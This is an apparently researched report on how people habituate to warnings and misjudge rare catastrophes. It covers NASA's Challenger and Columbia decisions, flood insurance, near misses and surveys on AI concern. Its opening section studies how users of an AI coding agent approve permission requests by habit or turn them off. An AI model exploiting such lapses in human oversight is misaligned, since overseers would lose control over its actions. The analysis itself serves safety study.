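- Testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.
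- Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of individual requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Suppose reading a request properly takes 10 seconds and 1 in 10,000 commands is dangerous. A user would spend about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command, which is worthwhile only if the command would do more than 28 hours' worth of damage. Skipping most of the reading may be sensible for someone working on a copy of a small project, but it would be reckless for someone with access to a company's customer database.

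The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they evidently still paid attention to some of what it asked them. Both sensible neglect and habituation predict this difference, because a plan contains more information than a single command and people see fewer plans. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the 39 percent does not measure how well they spot danger.

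Many users have turned off most permission requests. According to Anthropic, about 48 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. They did this deliberately, so habituation to how a request looks can't directly explain it. They may have trusted the agent, or just found the requests annoying.

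### Careless or better at supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

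Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. With experience, they go from checking every action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Other figures from the company offer some support. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was becoming more reliable, trusting it more was at least partly justified.

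But the increase in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are watching for danger. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, whereas someone who has switched off the requests has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in more than 90 percent of cases, even experienced users don't intervene.

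Anthropic used its own AI model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons were obviously related to safety, although a correction could sometimes prevent harm.

Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. People who dislike the agent presumably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

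Watching an agent at work also has weaknesses. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to supervise agents, each necessary but limited: checking their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and setting limits beforehand. Agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before a person notices it.

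The usage data fit habituation, justified trust and a better method of supervision about equally well. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the work of new and experienced users, then count how many each group stops in time by refusing a request or interrupting. If experienced users stopped more of them despite approving fewer requests individually, they would have become better supervisors. The August experiment used planted commands but tested only people who approved requests one at a time.

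### Public warnings of AI catastrophe

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many similar warnings have followed. People might get used to them as they do to pop-ups, but no study appears to have tested this by showing people such warnings repeatedly and measuring how their response changes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran large survey experiments on headlines about existential risk from AI and found that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's present harms. However, they were testing whether one concern crowds out another, not how people respond after seeing many such headlines.

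The three processes would affect attention differently. If people are habituating, a warning in an unfamiliar form or from an unexpected person should get their attention again. Sensible neglect could start with the first warning, because most people can do little about the danger and the warning rarely tells them what to do. Attention would then be low but would not decline.

Learned distrust is harder to predict, because people must first decide that a warning was false. A tornado warning covers a named area for about an hour or less, and people soon know whether a tornado came. A warning that AI could one day cause a catastrophe has no such deadline, so another quiet year doesn't refute it. People may count it as a false alarm anyway, especially if they remember a predicted date that has passed. Surveys of public concern can't establish whether they do, because concern also depends on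 news about AI and people's own experience of using it.

An experiment could help distinguish habituation and sensible neglect from distrust. Researchers could send some people one warning and others ten over several months, and vary whether the wording changes, whether an earlier prediction has visibly failed, and whether the message suggests something useful to do. They would need to measure whether people read the later warnings and how likely people think a catastrophe is. If people stopped reading but their estimates stayed the same, habituation or sensible neglect would be the more likely explanation. If their estimates fell after a failed prediction, that would point to distrust.

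## Judging rare catastrophes from experience

People who judge the risk of a rare catastrophe from their own experience have usually seen nothing happen, and they often act as if the catastrophe were less likely than it is, while people who read the odds often act as if it were more likely. Psychologists call this difference between choices based on experience and choices based on stated probabilities the description–experience gap.

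### Choosing from samples

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click for free as often as they liked before making one choice that counted for money.

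| First option | Second option | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
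| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row is the most like a catastrophe. Students chose between a sure loss and a gamble that risked losing 32 and was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled. In all six rows, the difference is in the direction we would expect if people who sample give rare outcomes less weight than people who read about them. Only the difference in the second row was small enough to be due to chance.

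*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 such choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but about 7.5 points when both were risky. In choices with a safe option, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Deciding whether to shut down a dangerous plant at a known cost is a choice between a safe and a risky option, though a serious accident would be far rarer than any outcome in the table.

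### Small samples, recency and underweighting

The gap arises mainly because people see too few outcomes. The students in the 2004 experiment clicked a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of the time they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attributed the gap to this sampling error. On that view, people may correctly weight the outcomes they have seen but not have seen enough of them.

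Sampling error can't fully explain the gap. Wulff and his co-authors picked out the trials in which people had seen outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

Recency may contribute. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of the final choices and the first half only 59 percent. But Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people decided when to stop sampling. People may stop as soon as they see something decisive, which would make the last draws look influential even if they remembered the earlier ones perfectly.

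The third possible cause is genuine underweighting, in which people know how often an event has occurred but still give it too little weight. The evidence is mixed. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting in choices from experience and 14 that found overweighting. When one option was safe, people who sampled seemed to weight outcomes roughly in proportion to how often they had seen them. Part of the gap may therefore come from people who read the odds and give small probabilities too much weight.

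### What a quiet record can rule out

Small samples are a problem for judging rare catastrophes even if people remember and weigh everything correctly. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year therefore has a 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, chance of not happening in 20 years. In the button experiments, some students saw the rare loss and could have told the others. But when a catastrophe affects everyone, the whole population shares one sample, so there is an 82 percent chance that nobody has seen it in those 20 years.

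A record without catastrophes rules out risks high enough to make such a record surprising, which by convention means giving it less than a 5 percent chance. If p is the chance of a catastrophe in each of n independent trials, the cutoff is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without an event | Chance of this record if the risk is 1% per trial | Highest risk per trial not ruled out at 95% confidence |
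|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |

After 100 releases of a product without a catastrophe, its maker still can't rule out a risk of just under 3 percent per release. At that risk, another 100 releases would almost certainly include a catastrophe. The 24 successful Space Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident ruled out only risks above about 12 percent per flight. The true risk may be far below these upper limits, but the record alone can't show that it is.

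Ruling out very small risks takes an enormous number of trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that the average human driver has one failure per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would need about 300 million miles without a failure to show that they are at least as safe.

### How much a rational observer may relax

A quiet record is still some evidence of safety, so a rational observer should relax a little. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, a study of flood insurance, gives a standard formula for this:

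Estimated risk = (S + α)/(n + α + β)

S is the number of events in n trials, and α and β describe the observer's initial belief. The initial estimate is α/(α + β), and the initial belief counts as much as evidence from α + β trials.

An observer who starts with α = 1 and β = 99 has an initial estimate of 1 percent, with the weight of 100 trials. After 20 quiet years the estimate should fall to 1/120, or 0.83 percent, and after 100 quiet years to 0.5 percent. If the same initial estimate has the weight of 1,000 trials, 100 quiet years lower it only to 0.91 percent. If it has the weight of 10 trials, 20 quiet years lower it to 0.33 percent.

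Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how much to relax if they started with different levels of confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a conservative method meant to reduce this dependence on initial confidence by requiring only limited prior knowledge. The formula can justify lowering the perceived risk, but it gives no reason to accept more risk.

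### When the system has changed

These calculations assume that every trial carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the first release of a product has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that the risk doubles with each release. The first ten releases have a 90 percent chance of causing no catastrophe, but the eleventh carries a risk of about 10 percent. An observer who started with α = 1 and β = 99 and treated all the releases alike would estimate the eleventh release's risk at 0.9 percent.

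Engineers who assess self-driving cars face this problem whenever the software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a method for using safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, but the method relies on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That may be reasonable for a small bug fix, but it is much less so when developers have made a system more powerful or given it new tasks. Without some assumption connecting the versions, the count of safe trials starts again at each release, and a single safe trial rules out only risks above 95 percent.

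The risk can also change while the system stays the same. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that failure rates may depend on environmental conditions, so a million safe miles in dry weather are weak evidence that driving in snow is safe.

### Living with terrorist attacks

*The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* (Yechiam, Barron and Erev, 2005) compared how Israelis and foreign tourists reacted to a wave of attacks in Israel that began in autumn 2000. In October 2000, overnight hotel stays fell by almost 60 percent among foreigners and by about 10 percent among Israelis. Over the following year, foreigners' stays fell by another 80 percent, while Israelis' stays rose by 20 percent even though the attacks had not become less frequent.

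The researchers suggest that Israelis kept going out, came home unhurt and became less sensitive to the danger. Other possible explanations are that foreigners could easily take their holidays elsewhere, some Israelis went out to show solidarity, and hotels cut their prices. However, Israelis' hotel stays kept rising after January 2001, when the deals were best. In a telephone survey, 40 percent of 152 Haifa residents recalled planning to visit restaurants less often. Of these, 42 percent had changed their minds, on average after about a month.

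Yechiam and his co-authors then ran an experiment with 78 students. In each of 100 rounds, a risky option cost 1 unit but had a 0.5 percent chance of costing 200. A safer option cost 2, or 8 with the same small probability. All the students knew these figures. Among those who chose round by round and saw the results, 67 percent took the risky option most of the time, compared with about 40 percent in two groups who decided in advance.

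The students already knew the exact odds, so the quiet rounds gave them no new information about the risk. Rational updating therefore can't explain why experience made them bolder, unless they distrusted what they had been told. But the risky option cost slightly less on average, 1.995 units against 2.03, so becoming bolder was not a mistake. The groups were also small, with 24 to 30 students each.

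### Flood insurance

Gallagher used national data on flood insurance from 1990 to 2007 to study how caution changes after a disaster. American homeowners decide every year whether to buy this insurance, and a flood has almost no effect on its price. The number of policies per person was steady in the years before a flood, rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, and was 9 percent above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. The same thing happened when a community flooded again.

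Insurance may have declined because people forgot the flood, because those who remembered it moved away, or both. It declined faster in communities with growing populations, which presumably had more newcomers, but counties with high in-migration did not react significantly differently from the rest.

News coverage also affected demand. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, purchases rose by about a third as much as in flooded communities. The increase was no larger when the two communities had similar flood histories, even though the flood should then have been more informative.

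### Neglect before a disaster and alarm after it

Reliance on a small sample of recent events predicts both the neglect of rare dangers and the jump in insurance after a flood. It also fits many researchers' conclusion that people overreact to vivid disasters. Suppose people judge a 1 percent yearly risk only by what happened in the past 20 years. There is an 82 percent chance that they have seen no catastrophe and think the risk is zero. Otherwise, they have seen at least one and think the risk is 5 percent or more, at least five times the true figure.

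A jump in estimated risk after a disaster can also be reasonable. The observer who started with α = 1 and β = 99 has an estimate of 0.83 percent after 20 quiet years. If a catastrophe happens in year 21, the formula nearly doubles the estimate, to 1.65 percent.

Homeowners' demand for insurance returned to normal in about nine years, and this rapid return is harder to justify. After nine more quiet years, the same observer's estimate should still be 1.54 percent, and it would take 119 quiet years to get back to 0.83 percent. The comparison is loose because insurance purchases are only an indirect measure of people's beliefs. Still, Gallagher found that a model in which people use the whole flood record fitted the data poorly, and that a model giving less weight to older floods fitted better.

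Whether people were too relaxed before the flood or too worried after it depends on the actual risk and the price of insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* reports that relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States buy flood insurance voluntarily, which suggests that they neglect the risk. However, Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay premiums 30 to 40 percent higher than their expected damage, so some may reasonably decline.

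If alarm lasts about nine years after each disaster, people will spend more time unconcerned when disasters are rarer. If a disaster happened every 50 years on average, they would be alarmed less than a fifth of the time.

### When people know the odds as well

Telling people the odds may not help for long. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tend to prefer the gamble. The average loss is the same for both options, but the gamble has a 77 percent chance of producing no loss in five rounds.

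According to *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016), earlier research found that adding a description of the odds to people's experience made rare events affect their choices more, especially when they had little experience. A published risk estimate may therefore influence newcomers more than people who have lived with the danger for years. But Gallagher (2014) points out that homeowners seemed to neglect older floods even though detailed flood maps summarised the danger.

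People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events when asked, but give those events too little weight when choosing from experience. Barron and Yechiam (2009) examined this pattern in three laboratory experiments and a field study, reported in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. A survey in which people name a high probability of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that they would give up something useful to avoid it.

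## Near misses and the normalization of deviance

Many safety records understate how often accidents nearly happened. A drifting tanker may miss the rocks because the wind changes, or a part may crack halfway through without failing. People often count these near misses as successes, although they should learn more from them than from uneventful years, because near misses show how a disaster could happen.

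Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. They exclude disasters that someone averts with a heroic last-minute effort, since luck did not decide the outcome.

Near misses are easy to misread because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well, even though they knew everything the doctor had known, so the result added no evidence about the decision. Outcomes can be useful evidence when the person judging knows less than the decision-maker, because a bad result may expose a mistake that nobody mentioned.

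### Praise for a lucky manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people recognize when luck has prevented a failure. Participants, who included students and NASA managers and contractors, read about a manager who, under time pressure, launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw or getting a peer review. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun in a way that let it keep sending data. In a third, the spacecraft happened to be facing the wrong way and was lost.

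According to the journal's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), participants judged the lucky manager more favourably than the unlucky one and more deserving of promotion. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen later wrote in *Harvard Business Review* (2011) that the lucky manager was rated about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems. Participants therefore barely blamed the lucky manager for a flaw that had nearly destroyed the spacecraft.

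Companies that promote people on this basis will reward risk-taking that happens to succeed. Suppose a shortcut has a 10 percent chance of ruining a project. A manager who takes it on five projects has a 59 percent chance of ruining none of them, and will have finished sooner than more careful colleagues. A NASA paper, *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, points out that a programme with many near misses can likewise look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

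### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near miss can also change what people do next. In an experiment that Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe in the same article, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms undamaged. About 75 percent of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

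Participants in both groups said they knew the risk was 40 percent. This looks like a rise in accepted risk with no change in perceived risk, which few habituation experiments could demonstrate. However, if the risk was 40 percent in each storm, a rover that survived three storms had only a 22 percent chance of doing so. Some participants may therefore have repeated the official figure while privately doubting it, which would have been sensible.

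Experience with real hazards does not seem to stop near misses from making people less cautious. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance in a hypothetical choice. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Near-miss information also made people less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, even when the stated probability of damage varied.

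Some near misses make people more careful instead. Tinsley and colleagues attribute the difference to how people interpret the event. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, residents may see a disaster that did not happen and conclude the town is resilient. If a falling tree destroys the car next to theirs, they are more likely to see a disaster that almost happened and to take precautions. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and operating an oil rig in the path of a storm.

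These decisions were hypothetical, and people with homes and savings at stake may behave differently. It can also be reasonable to relax after a near miss. If a house withstands the full force of a hurricane, its owner has some evidence that it is strong. The mistake is to draw the same conclusion when the hurricane bypassed the house, because its strength was never tested.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

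The sociologist Diane Vaughan moved the discussion from individuals to organisations in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA and its contractor came to accept departures from their own safety standard because nothing bad had followed.

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two solid-fuel boosters were made of stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty protected them from the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings.

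*An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, covers the history of these seals. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. | Thiokol thought this unimportant. A Marshall engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". |
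| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring. | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight. |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one. |
| February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in two joints on the same flight. | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A damaged ring had sealed in the laboratory at 0.095, so flights continued. |
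| January 1985 | At 53°F, gas got past primary rings in both boosters and heated a backup ring. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable". |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches. The backup had eroded too. | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight. |
| August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall listed all the damage for NASA headquarters. | They advised that it was safe to keep flying while they looked for a solution. |

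Each decision changed what counted as normal for the next. The original standard allowed no erosion, but by 1984 it allowed up to 0.090 inches. When a ring lost almost twice that much, managers blamed an inadequate leak test and flew again. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, agreed under questioning that he had waived the constraint after damage exceeded the predicted maximum.

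The damage seemed less alarming once engineers could explain it, and what had been a surprise became an expected side effect of a safety check. Engineers had worked out that gas burned through small holes in the putty and struck the rings behind it. They knew that their leak test could make these holes by forcing air through the joint, but they raised the test pressure to be sure that the rings sealed. The Commission found damage in the joints between segments on one flight in nine before the test pressure there rose to 200 pounds per square inch, and on more than half the flights afterwards.

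The numerical limit was also less reliable than it appeared. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, examined the formula that officials used to predict erosion. Some of the measurements behind the formula were twice as high as the fitted curve and others were half as high, so the 5 percent margin between 0.090 and 0.095 offered little protection.

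Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. Feynman, a physicist who sat on the Commission, compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety margin, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

### What 24 successful flights could show

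Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights could not settle this disagreement and should hardly have changed anyone's mind. A run that long had a 79 percent chance of happening if each flight had a 1 percent chance of failure, and was almost certain at the managers' rate.

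Other evidence supported the engineers. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. By the time the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

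In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe three views of how a run of successes affects the next attempt. The first is that the chance of success stays the same. The second is that failure becomes more likely, because people become complacent and cut safety margins. The third is that success becomes more likely, because past successes show that people know what they are doing. Starbuck and Milliken argue that NASA's managers came to hold the third view but acted as the second describes, which made failure more likely.

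"Fine-tuning", or cutting safety margins, is often sensible. Engineers build in more strength than they expect to need, and experience may show that some of it wastes money. But if an organisation keeps cutting as long as nothing breaks, it will find the limit only when something fails.

### Did the managers knowingly accept more danger?

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted escalating risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". This sounds like upward drift in the risk they would tolerate, and the early objections support that reading. In 1979, Marshall's engineers called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". They would presumably have refused to fly with eroding seals and no dependable backup if asked to accept both at once.

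Vaughan argues that engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures, which included requesting waivers, reviewed each new problem and sincerely concluded that the joint was still safe enough. She disagrees with the idea that managers knowingly gambled. On this view, the main change was in how dangerous they thought erosion was. They underestimated the risk, but the level of risk they were willing to accept may not have changed much.

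The documents do not fully show which of the two accounts is right. Laboratory tests gave managers some new evidence that damaged rings could seal, so their confidence had a basis, though a weak one. Many also continued to assume that the backup ring would work in most cases after NASA had officially stopped relying on it. But the fail-safe rule was a written limit, and waiving it raised the risk that NASA formally accepted, regardless of what individual managers believed.

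Vaughan also argues that the warning signs looked weaker at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Some seemed unlikely to recur, such as the effect of a record cold spell in Florida. Others became so frequent that people saw them as routine.

The night before *Challenger*'s launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. The Commission included them and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a percent.

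This pattern looks a little clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, and its count covers only the joints between segments. Seals in the nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather, and the primary ring that failed completely in April 1985 did so at 75°F. Even so, Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold and argued against the launch, so the danger could be seen beforehand.

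### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

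Earlier foam strikes had damaged heat-resistant tiles, which technicians repaired between flights. Managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying while it investigated the cause. When engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing in orbit, managers did not obtain them. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a presentation on NASA's culture, says managers had become convinced, "with little corroboration", that a foam strike could not be a concern.

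The similarity to the O-rings is striking, particularly because NASA had reorganised its safety work after *Challenger* and Vaughan's book had been available for seven years. Knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to keep it from recurring. But both accidents involved the same organisation and type of vehicle, so they are not independent tests of Vaughan's theory.

### Disasters make a biased sample

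The managers who compared only the damaged flights made a mistake that also affects the study of disasters. Researchers choose cases such as *Challenger* because they ended badly, then look back for warning signs that people tolerated. This method can't show how often organisations tolerate such signs without coming to harm.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether accepting a recurring fault makes an accident more likely, because they leave out the plants that had no accident. Suppose that ten of 1,000 chemical plants have a major accident, and investigators find that nine of the ten had come to accept some recurring fault. If 891 of the other 990 plants had done the same, the accident rate is 1 percent both among plants that accepted a fault and among those that did not. If only 99 of them had, the rate is 8.3 percent among plants that accepted a fault and about 0.1 percent among the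 rest.

Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its rules for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines, though those engines never destroyed a shuttle. At first, NASA certified an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had each run for twice that time. It then applied this rule to separate components. Later it allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had already found cracks. Finally, officials proposed to count only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. But engineers also redesigned the blades, which seemed to stop the cracking.

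In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They concede that the full evidence for such a process exists only after the failure it predicts. They cite a systematic review by Sedlar and co-authors (2023) of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalization in every industry. These findings suggest that the process is common, but they don't show that it makes accidents more likely. If nearly every organisation normalizes some deviance, the concept is little use for predicting which ones will fail.

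Vaughan later compared NASA with air traffic control, where disasters are rare. Controllers must keep aircraft a set distance apart, and any breach counts as an error even if the aircraft were never going to collide. Shuttle engineers had no comparable rule for O-ring erosion and had to invent limits as they went along. The fixed rule is a plausible reason for air traffic control's better safety record, but controllers' work is also much more standardised, and they get far more practice at it.

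Airlines allow a stronger comparison because many of them operate similar aircraft, and most have no accident in a given year. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own or at another company, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This agrees with the hurricane experiments, although the study was observational and did not measure how staff interpreted each incident.

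### Turning near misses into lessons

People often have good reasons to keep quiet about a near miss. A pilot who reports flying too low may lose her licence, and she will probably face no penalty if she says nothing. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

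The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response to this crash. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes their names, and its analysts alert airlines, airports or regulators to hazards that appear in the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person files a report within ten days.

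There is good evidence that protection encourages people to report. After Denmark guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment in 2001, its air traffic control provider received 980 reports in a year, up from about 15. It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. Flying became much safer in the decades after 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment improved too. A rise in reports could also mean that people are more open or that the system is becoming more dangerous.

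Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) described two parts of the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro in which serious injuries fell as near-miss reporting rose. The result is encouraging, but a company that starts to promote reporting usually makes other safety improvements at the same time, and the study had no comparison group.

Someone also has to recognise that an event was a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Leaders may have emphasised safety more on missions already under scrutiny, so their message may not have caused the difference.

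Reporting a problem does little good if managers can close the report without fixing it. NASA had a system for tracking the O-ring damage and a formal launch constraint. In December 1985, Thiokol asked to close the file because, according to one of its engineers, Marshall wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but somebody marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so the constraint did not come up at the final review before *Challenger* flew five days later.

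## Public and expert judgments of AI risk over time

American surveys that repeat the same question don't show a lasting fall in worry about AI as the technology spreads. Worry rose sharply between late 2022 and summer 2023. Since then it has either stayed level or dipped and recovered, depending on the question. If people were getting used to AI as they get used to warm winters, worry should have fallen.

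### American surveys since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording changed slightly after 2021 and has stayed the same since. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) provides the figures by age group.

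| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The latest survey had 3,488 respondents, and the earlier ones had roughly 5,000 to 11,000. The big jump came after the December 2022 survey, which took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Over the next eight months, OpenAI released GPT-4, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, but two surveys aren't enough to tell which event mattered more.

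Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, but the age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell in every survey, from 59 to 47 percent, which is the closest these data come to showing habituation to AI. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39 to 55 percent in two years. Most people under 30 use chatbots, so if familiarity reduced concern, their concern should have been among the first to fall.

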